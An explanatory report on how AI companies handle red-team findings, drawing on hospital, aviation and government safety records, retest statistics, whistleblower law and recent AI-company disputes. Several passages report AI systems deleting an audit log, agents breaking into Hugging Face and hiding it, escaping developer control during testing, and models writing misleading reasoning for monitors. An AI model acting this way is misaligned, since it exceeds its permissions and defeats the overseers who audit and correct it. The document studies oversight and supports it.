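Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and would rather a company admit that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its procedures. They also warn against using the number of stops as a score, because a high number could mean either alert supervisors or careless earlier work. They prefer to count the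 decisions that changed after a challenge.

People are more likely to use a power when they risk little by using it. Bank supervisors send many letters for each licence they withdraw. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. A company could let its head of safety delay a launch by 48 hours without permission, in addition to any veto. A two-day delay is rarely worth fighting over, and it may be long enough to run the test that resolves the disagreement.

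The company can also rehearse by asking an on-call engineer once a quarter, without warning, to stop a harmless run at 3 a.m., and timing how long it takes. If the engineer has to wake a manager for permission, the engineer has the authority only on paper. The 35 seconds that OpenAI reports start from the instruction to stop, so they don't include any time the engineer spends deciding whether to give it.

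### Softened findings

Giving safety staff more power could make their reports less honest. If a finding of "unsafe" automatically blocks a launch, everybody involved has a reason to argue over whether to use the word. A head of safety who has already blocked one launch this year may write "some concerns remain" about the next, to avoid seeming obstructive and to stay invited to executives' planning meetings. An executive who reads that mild report may then launch in good faith.

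One of the better arguments for letting executives overrule findings is that testers can then be blunt, because they are reporting what they found and not deciding the launch by themselves. The executive also can't shift responsibility for the launch onto them. If the head of safety has a veto, an executive can treat a decision not to use it as proof that the model is safe, and blame safety staff if it isn't.

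An executive who has to sign for an override may still pressure testers to write a finding that needs no signature. It helps if the people who write the finding don't also negotiate over the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going through, and that public summaries should leave out the names of people who objected. The company should keep the testers' first draft on file internally with the version the executive received, so that anyone investigating later can compare them.

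## Following a finding through to a verified fix

An executive who doesn't overrule a finding usually agrees that somebody should fix the problem, but the fix may not happen or may not work. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 after repairing the shared software service, agents were back on the internet by the next day.

Long before AI companies existed, hospitals, governments and accident investigators began counting what happens after people agree to a fix. Their records can help an AI company decide what to count and which numbers to distrust.

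### Strong and weak remedies

When a hospital's mistake kills or badly harms a patient, staff often carry out a *root cause analysis*, an investigation of why it happened that ends in recommendations. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) examined all 227 such investigations in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. An expert rated the 1,137 recommendations by how likely they were to work and to last, and judged 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the investigations, staff made no strong recommendation.

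The ratings follow a ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. A remedy ranks higher if it depends less on people continuing to do the right thing. The last column applies the idea to the coding model that deleted its audit log.

| Strength | In a hospital | For the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Remind nurses to check which tube they are connecting | Tell the model in its instructions to keep the log |
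| Medium | Add the check to a list that nurses complete each time | Alert an engineer when the model tries to delete the log |
| Strong | Buy tubes that don't fit the wrong socket | Store the log where the model can't delete it |

Retraining the model is hard to rank as a remedy. Fatigue won't undo the retraining, as it might undo a nurse's training at the end of a long shift, but the model may behave differently on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A company should probably treat retraining as a medium-strength remedy at best until testers have tried the model on unfamiliar tasks.

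The ratings are predictions of which remedies will work, and Hibbert and colleagues did not measure whether the accidents stopped. Weak remedies are still useful, because a hospital can send a reminder today but may need a year to replace its equipment. However, the reminder can become the whole remedy, as it may have in the 31 Victorian investigations that produced only weak recommendations. *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* cites a survey in which most of the Dutch hospital executives responsible for safety said that serious events kept recurring and that weak recommendations might be part of the reason.

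National investigators in England have done no better. Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, rated 39 of the investigators' recommendations and found 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong. National bodies might reasonably write policies and leave stronger measures to local hospitals, but the investigators also admitted softening some recommendations after the recipients called them unachievable. The recipients complained that nobody had shown them the size of the problem or the cost of solving it. The recommendations rarely specified who was responsible for carrying them out.

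An AI red team is also tempted to ask for less than the problem requires, since executives agree more readily to a small request. If the testers reduce "store the log elsewhere" to "tell the model to keep the log", they may get agreement quickly but leave the problem unfixed.

Hospitals also struggle with the number of reports. Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in 2016 that their reporting systems collect too much and investigate too little. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 health workers described shortcomings in how their employers handled reports. Their most common complaint, made in 19 of 65 comments, was that reporting rarely changed anything, and 12 comments were about never hearing back.

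Hibbert and colleagues suggest that hospitals analyse similar incidents together instead of investigating each one separately. An AI company whose monitors raise hundreds of alerts can likewise group those with the same cause into one finding and investigate it properly. It can also keep counting the alerts, because a working repair should make them stop.

### The lessons of Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, British officials spent four days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of a real one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) traces what happened to the exercise's 22 lessons.

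| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Ministers discuss pandemic flu and ask for a programme of work, but nobody mentions the exercise's main conclusion |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| August 2017 | The official in charge of emergency planning warns that the Department of Health has too few people on the programme |
| April 2018 | Two ministers write that "a lot has been achieved" and promise another update in early 2019, a year after the original deadline for finishing |
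| November 2018 | The board begins a year without meetings |
| June 2020 | Fourteen of the 22 lessons are still incomplete, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic |

Nobody with authority appears to have rejected the lessons. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had been reassured to hear of "a resourced structure to make it happen". But the committee of ministers above the board had not met since February 2017, and officials had already warned about the resources. He would have learned more from a count of finished lessons than from knowing that a board existed.

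Several witnesses blamed the delay on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic planning. The board stopped meeting after November 2018, when its chair reminded members that giving priority to some work should not mean neglecting the rest. The inquiry accepts that the preparations caused delay but thinks the programme would have missed its deadline anyway.

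One unfinished task can also hold up others. Officials in Wales seem to have decided to do nothing until the UK board had updated the national flu strategy, which it never did. The same could happen at an AI company if three teams wait for a new monitoring system before fixing their own problems. Each fix then needs a date after which the team stops waiting and makes a simpler fix instead.

Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have fully prepared Britain, because a list of fixes can only cover problems the test was able to find. Cygnus was about flu and gave nobody a chance to practise stopping the spread of a disease, so its lessons would probably not have produced a system for testing millions of people. They would have helped with other things, such as care home capacity, which officials had repeatedly identified as a problem.

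The inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, a plan that specifies each step and who will take it. They should also report to their parliaments on preparedness at least every three years, including which recommendations they have accepted or rejected. The UK Government (2025) had marked this last recommendation "closed" by June, less than a year after the inquiry made it. A recurring duty can't be finished, so "closed" must mean something weaker, perhaps that the government has arranged to report. In March 2026 the UK Government promised to track its later commitments to the inquiry on a dashboard. Parliament will learn more from the dashboard if the government also defines what counts as complete.

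### A firewall that only watched

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a red-team assessment that an American infrastructure organisation had requested. The managers in that case eventually acted.

The organisation's security staff had warned management that one of its web servers was running outdated, insecure software. Management accepted the risk. The staff then started a programme that let outsiders look for flaws, and a participant broke in through that same software. This helped the staff win management's support, and they installed a firewall to filter out malicious requests.

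But they set the firewall to monitoring mode, so it could record attacks but not block them. They either had no process for testing whether the repair worked or didn't follow it properly. CISA's red team later found a *web shell* on the server, a small program that lets an outsider run commands there. The earlier participant had probably left it there. The team used it to get in, spread to several other servers within a week, and after about two weeks controlled a machine that manages logins across the organisation's Windows computers.

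The break-in gives some support to the idea that a working attack persuades executives better than a warning does. But the organisation was still vulnerable after management had changed its mind. A register that tracked only whether management had agreed and whether the firewall was installed would have shown the job as complete, though a single simulated attack would have revealed that the firewall was set up wrongly. An AI company could make the same mistake with a filter that records dangerous requests but lets the model answer them.

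A smaller repair in the same assessment went better. CISA's team created new accounts and gave them administrator privileges. The organisation's alert for this was switched off. After the team pointed this out, staff turned the alert on, the team repeated the action, and the organisation sent back a screenshot of the alert. This verified that the alert worked, but not that anyone would respond to a real one, and CISA found that staff had left many other alerts unread.

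### What different systems count as done

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but can only recommend changes. The acceptance rate for its recommendations stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, according to its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). Under its *Status Definitions* from the same period, the board closed a recommendation as "acceptable" when the recipient's reply indicated that it had taken suitable action. The board did not formally study the resulting benefits. It also closes recommendations that a newer one has replaced or that no longer apply, for example because the company has gone out of business.

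The average closure rate can be high even when one recipient does very little. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of the board's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. The board had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. According to a journalism centre's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. Journalists may count differently from the board, so these figures aren't directly comparable with its own rate. But an AI company that reports a closure rate should also report it for each team responsible for repairs.

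Dividing the recommendations closed in a year by those issued that year also doesn't give a success rate, because the two counts can cover different recommendations. The NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* records that the office covering railways and pipelines issued 38 recommendations that year and closed 31 as acceptable, a ratio of 82%. But 34 of the 38 came from a single June 2024 report on the derailment of a train carrying dangerous chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page explains that recommendations usually take several years to close, so most of the 31 were probably older ones.

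Several years is far too long for an AI company, which might replace a model two or three times in a single year. Even urgent recommendations can go unaddressed for months. In July 2026, six months after making 50 recommendations about a mid-air collision in Washington, the NTSB complained that it was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decides for itself whether an agency's action meets the purpose of a recommendation. According to GAO's *Performance* page, agencies had implemented 78% of its past recommendations in the 2026 financial year, just short of its 80% target. The rate rose from 70% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, but some of that increase may come from GAO's switch to a five-year implementation rate in 2025.

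Counting partial repairs can also raise a fix rate. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) gives a headline figure for its work on overlapping federal programmes: Congress and agencies have "fully or partially addressed" about 77% of 2,148 items. GAO also publishes the share fully addressed, 72%, so readers can choose which figure to use.

In England, a coroner who investigates an unexplained death and believes that other people could die in the same way must write to someone able to prevent those deaths. The recipient must reply within 56 days, saying what they have done or plan to do, or explaining why they will do nothing. The coroner cannot require them to act. England's patient safety investigators publish the replies they receive, and one investigator told Peerally and colleagues that a reply may sound positive when "they're not going to do anything".

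To establish whether a recommendation has been carried out, the NTSB has relied largely on what recipients tell it, GAO makes its own judgement, and a coroner is entitled to a written response. None of them can repeat the accident to see whether the remedy works. Testers at AI companies often need only an afternoon to rerun the test that exposed a problem, so the companies have much less excuse for counting a promised fix as a completed one.

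### One register, three success rates

Suppose a red team reports 40 findings in a year. Executives accept 36 of them and engineers mark 28 as closed. Testers retest 20 of those, and 14 pass.

| What the company counts | Findings | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by an executive | 36 | 90% |
| Marked closed by an engineer | 28 | 70% |
| Retested and passed | 14 | 35% |

The company could truthfully announce any of these three percentages, but only the last counts verified fixes. Fourteen of the 20 retests were successful, which is also 70%, so "70%" could describe either the engineers' claims or the testers' results.

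The company may have solved more than 35% of the problems, because nobody has checked eight of the closed findings. If those eight pass at the same 70% rate as the others, they would add 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 working repairs and bring the total to about 49%. If all eight work, the total is 55%. But the testers may have checked the hardest repairs first, or engineers may have put forward the ones they trusted most, so the eight could be better or worse than the ones already checked. The simplest solution is to retest all eight. If there isn't time, the testers should retest every serious finding and choose among the rest at random.

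The six that failed need attention first. An executive who reads the register thinks the company has fixed them, and may launch a product that depends on them. A clearer version of the same register would reopen them:

- The company has verified fixes for 14 findings.
- Eight repairs are waiting for a retest.
- Fourteen accepted findings have no working repair, counting the six that failed.
- Executives did not accept four.

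The last four findings need either a record of who overruled them or a reply explaining why the testers were wrong. The company should not count them as closed, because accepting a risk does not fix the problem.

Percentages also weight all findings equally. If the 14 verified fixes are for minor faults and the five most dangerous findings have not been repaired, the 35% figure is far too favourable. The executive should see the serious findings listed individually, with their dates.

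### What each entry needs

Hospitals already have a sensible routine for this. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American society of healthcare risk managers, tells hospitals to make sure each action's owner knows about it and to hold a follow-up meeting within 60 days. They should then check data on whether the action worked, design a new one if necessary, escalate concerns about unfinished actions, and confirm that staff keep to the plan for 12 to 18 months.

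An AI company can use the same steps on a shorter timetable. The entry for the audit log might look like this.

| Part of the entry | The coding model |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named engineer who can change which files the model may delete |
| Deadline | Noon on Wednesday, the day before launch |
| Retest | The red team runs 150 new tasks and finds every log complete |
| If the repair is late | The model launches without permission to delete any files |

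**The owner** should be one person with the means to do the work. Peerally and colleagues heard from an investigator who spent half the time working out who to talk to in large national bodies. If the fix needs another team's staff, the entry should also name the executive who has agreed to provide them.

There needs to be a consequence for missing a deadline. When the Cygnus programme fell a year behind, ministers promised another update, and nothing else seems to have changed. Under the scheme in the table, the company loses a feature if a repair is late, without anyone having to complain. For a model already on sale, the company could switch off the risky feature if it is still unfixed after 30 days. An owner who needs longer should have to ask someone who isn't working to the same deadline.

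Harsh consequences for missing a deadline may lead owners to set distant deadlines or make the quickest repair they can call complete. The testers should therefore approve the deadline, and only they should be able to mark a finding closed.

The retest has to be large enough to catch a repair that did nothing. The model originally deleted the log in 4 of 50 runs, or 8%. If the repair is useless, there is still a 43% chance that ten new runs will show no deletions (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). Fifty runs reduce that chance to about 1.5%. But the 8% figure is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be as low as 2%. At that rate, fifty runs would show no deletions 36% of the time even with a useless repair, and it would take 150 runs to reduce the chance to about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

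A strong remedy can need much less testing. If the log sits on a server that the model can't change, the testers can use the model's permissions to try to delete it and confirm that the attempt fails. That is another reason to redesign the system rather than instruct the model, which may follow an instruction 149 times and ignore it the next time.

The retest should use new tasks, because engineers may have used the old ones to design the repair. Testers should also look for the harm in other forms. For example, a model that can no longer delete its log might stop writing to it, and a test that only checks whether the file exists would miss this.

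A verified fix can also stop working. Someone may shorten the model's instructions and remove the line about the log, or a new version of the model may behave differently. Most AI models would go through several versions in the 12 to 18 months that ASHRM recommends, so a company should retest the fix whenever it changes the model or its permissions. An automated retest takes little more than computing time.

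### What AI companies publish about repairs

OpenAI's public accounts of its repairs mostly cover single incidents, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o or the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the break-in early. This resembles a retest, but the result may partly reflect tuning on those same runs. A better test would use attacks that the monitors' builders had never seen. OpenAI could have outsiders design these attacks and publish how many the monitors caught.

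Anthropic's grades for its own progress towards its public goals will be more useful than a list of intentions. But a goal such as better security is much broader than a single finding, so a company can make good progress on it while a particular flaw remains. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a good place to publish the counts from a register.

A company has good reason not to describe unrepaired flaws, because attackers could use the details. It could still publish four numbers that would give attackers almost no help: how many serious findings it accepted, how many it retested, how many passed the retest, and how long the oldest unrepaired one has been open.

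## Taking a finding to the board, regulators or the public

When a serious finding has gone unfixed for months, the testers may conclude that the responsible executive will not act. They can then drop the finding or report it to someone else. The table lists the four main recipients in the order an employee would usually try them.

| Recipient | What the recipient can compel | What the employee risks |
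|---|---|---|
| The board or its safety committee | Almost anything, including cancelling a release | The executive's goodwill, and perhaps the job |
| An outside evaluator | Only what its contract with the company allows | Dismissal for sharing confidential information |
| A regulator | Documents and fines, and sometimes an end to the activity | Retaliation, which the law forbids in some cases |
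| The public | Nothing directly | Dismissal or a lawsuit, with little legal protection in the United States |

The board comes first because it has the most power and because employees can usually write to their own directors without breaking confidentiality. An employee who thinks people are in immediate danger may have good reason to skip a step.

### The board and its safety committee

Directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds permit it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment to this when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025.

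The committee can use that power only on problems it hears about, and executives supply most of what directors read. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Sam Altman had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the removal was not about product safety, so this isn't an example of a board acting on a safety finding. But it does suggest that directors need the staff's support for a decision to last.

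Writing to directors can also be risky. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom it accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that he had given directors a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company cited this as one reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised with the board had led to his dismissal.

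California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires some companies to provide a route to the board that doesn't depend on an executive's cooperation. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the law covers developers who have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. Others probably do now, because newer models take more computing power to train.

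These larger developers must let safety staff report a danger anonymously inside the company. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the company must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

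The monthly update should prevent the silence that hospital staff complained about after reporting incidents. But directors might not see a report filed the day after a quarterly briefing for three months, and the average delay would be about six and a half weeks. The company could release the model in that time, and the directors aren't required to respond to the report.

Anonymity may not protect testers much if only three people ran the test, because the executive can guess who reported the finding. Reporting every decision to override a finding to the board would protect them better.

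### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check a finding without depending for promotion on an executive who dislikes it. But the company usually decides what the evaluator may see. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, but the two groups called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

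Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in September that his company's published reports, which can run to hundreds of pages, have a similar problem: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has since begun working with some. Altman said in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators more access.

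Testers could take a finding to embedded evaluators instead of the press, and the evaluators could read it before managers shorten it. But employees need to know what the company allows them to tell an evaluator, and a dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when an employee and the company disagree about this.

### OpenAI's October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. A week later the three published a letter about their dismissals, and each also posted a separate account on social media.

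| Former employee | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or put it in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked |

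The three also denied leaking concerns, published in a September news article, about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Forlini reports that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR.

OpenAI responded that an investigation had found all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published details of any violation. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators in the company.

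Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule about documents and also be unwelcome for speaking out. Two pieces of evidence would help separate these explanations: whether OpenAI has dismissed other people for similar breaches unrelated to safety, and whether it gave Korbak written limits on what he could tell METR. The Safety and Security Committee could ask OpenAI for both. It was one of three bodies to which the former employees addressed their letter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

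Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals may make their former colleagues more cautious, because they know that a conversation with an evaluator may have led to a dismissal but don't know which conversation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, since a careless email could reveal how to get around a safeguard or train a stronger model. It could protect that information and still encourage staff to talk to evaluators by listing what they may share and naming someone to answer questions about borderline cases within a day.

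### What the law protects in California

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a finding to California's attorney general or federal authorities, or internally to a person with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a catastrophic danger.

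The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who comes across the red team's transcript probably doesn't qualify, and neither do the outside contractors who do much of today's red teaming. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

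The risk must also be catastrophic, meaning that it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A coding model that deletes its audit log would rarely meet that definition. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

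Under SB 53, if a qualifying employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also ask the court for an order against the company. But METR is not on the law's list of recipients, so SB 53 probably didn't protect anything Korbak or Balesni told METR. Any warnings they gave their managers about a catastrophic danger might be protected.

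Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, such deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

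The Hugging Face break-in would be a hard case under that definition. It began in an evaluation, and NPR reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. That evaluation was not designed to bring out deception, so the exception may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree, and an employee deciding whether to call the attorney general would have to guess how a judge would rule.

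### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Legislators removed the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it, so employees in New York rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers anyone who reasonably believes an employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. For a product engineer, the general law may be more useful than California's protection for safety staff.

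The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. These powers took effect in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year, and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities in good faith.

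| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who has protection from retaliation | Safety staff, under SB 53 | Employees in general, under an older law | Anyone who learned of a breach through work |

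A $1 million fine is a tenth of what a delay cost the company in the earlier example, so it would not by itself persuade an executive to wait. The European maximum would be $600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion.

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it can protect someone who goes to the press. That person must normally have reported to the authorities first and received no proper response within the deadline, usually three months. If the danger is imminent, they can go public at once. Most of the people who test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models work in the United States. They could warn EU regulators, but if their employer fired them they would probably have to rely on American law.

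### When the regulator depends on the company

A regulator can also have trouble getting information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's other lost agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. These laws allow a court to order a company to end a danger, which may matter more to OpenAI than the fines in SB 53.

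Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet judged these allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal reasons for withholding some documents. Regulators need protected employees partly because they don't know what to ask for. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, a single employee who knew which incidents mattered could have told him more than the company did.

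### The aviation agency's red team

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw airline security in the United States and had its own red team, which tried to carry weapons and fake bombs through airport security. In May 2003, Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the commission investigating the attacks that the testers had succeeded up to 90% of the time.

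According to Dzakovic, the FAA did little with these results. He said managers ordered the team not to write up some findings, and not to return to the worst airports to check whether anyone had fixed the problems. He also said the agency began warning airports before the supposedly secret tests. If so, the managers kept the red team but took away the written records, repeat tests and surprise that make its findings useful.

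After the attacks, Dzakovic complained to the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures from federal employees. The office passed his complaint to the Department of Transportation, whose inspector general investigated. In March 2003 the office announced that the investigation had confirmed that the red team was grossly mismanaged and that this had put the public in danger. That finding does not establish that managers deliberately buried the results.

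The investigation also did not establish that a better-run red team would have prevented the attacks. FAA rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so the hijackers could have taken such knives on board even if the screeners had made no mistakes.

The FAA regulated the airlines and could have fined those that failed its tests. So a regulator can fail to act on a finding, just as an executive can. Official confirmation came about a year and a half after the September 11 attacks. Dzakovic remained a federal employee but said that his new agency gave him menial work. An AI tester who goes to a regulator should keep copies of whatever the law allows, because investigators may not ask for them until something has gone wrong.

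### Going public

In November 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic took a broader worry to the press. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

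Mills's report is good evidence that the worry exists, but not of how common it is or whether it is correct. Two dozen people could be a small minority of the companies' staff, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. The article includes no test results that an outsider could check, and readers can't tell whether the executives had seen the same evidence and weighed it differently.

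OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might hold back even when this was expensive. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so Anthropic's reply is a fair answer to employees who would keep the strongest models inside the companies, but a weaker one to those who want to stop training.

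Publicity can bring in people with the authority to give a company orders, which the public itself lacks. The two OpenAI employees who had complained about monitoring achieved little by emailing executives, and got much more attention after the New York Times wrote about them. Publicity may also make executives less willing to back down, since backing down after a newspaper story looks like admitting that the story was right.

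Confidentiality agreements make it risky for employees to take a finding to the public. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released former employees from those promises. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, however, and an employee who gives a reporter a test result may break them. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so its employees can also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission if they think the company misled investors about its safeguards. The Commission forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports.

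Some alarms will also be wrong, and a large staff makes this more likely. Suppose a company has 300 people who could raise a public alarm, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of becoming sincerely but mistakenly convinced that a model is about to cause a disaster. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will do so is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

So even a company with safe models would face a mistaken alarm in most years if everyone acted alone. If each of them first showed the evidence to an informed colleague or an embedded evaluator who catches nine in ten mistakes, the chance of a mistaken alarm in a given year would fall to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. A second reader may also talk someone out of a correct alarm, particularly if the reader works for the executive in question. The reader should therefore have nothing to gain from the launch, and the employee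 should remain free to disagree with the reader.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On November 30, 2026, Amodei called for a federal law that would give these warnings more force. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
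2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly an employee's access to its safety practices and risk controls.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
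5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would give testers somewhere to take a warning before a training run finishes. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks anything, so that officials can't make secret or arbitrary decisions. This would also give a company the chance to show that an alarm was mistaken. The third principle would help directors and regulators, who now get most of their information from executives. To be useful in a dispute, though, the evaluators must be able to report to the government without the company's approval, and the company should not be able to end their contract for doing so.

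Anthropic has taken a few of these steps voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on improving future ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay cost the company, or whether an internal finding contributed to it.

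David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which businesses with many small custom models would find much harder to bear. This objection would be strong against a law covering every model but is weaker against one limited to frontier models, which few small companies train, so its strength depends largely on how Congress defines "frontier".

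FindLaw's text of SB 53 shows that California has already tried to deal with this by reserving its heavier duties for large developers.

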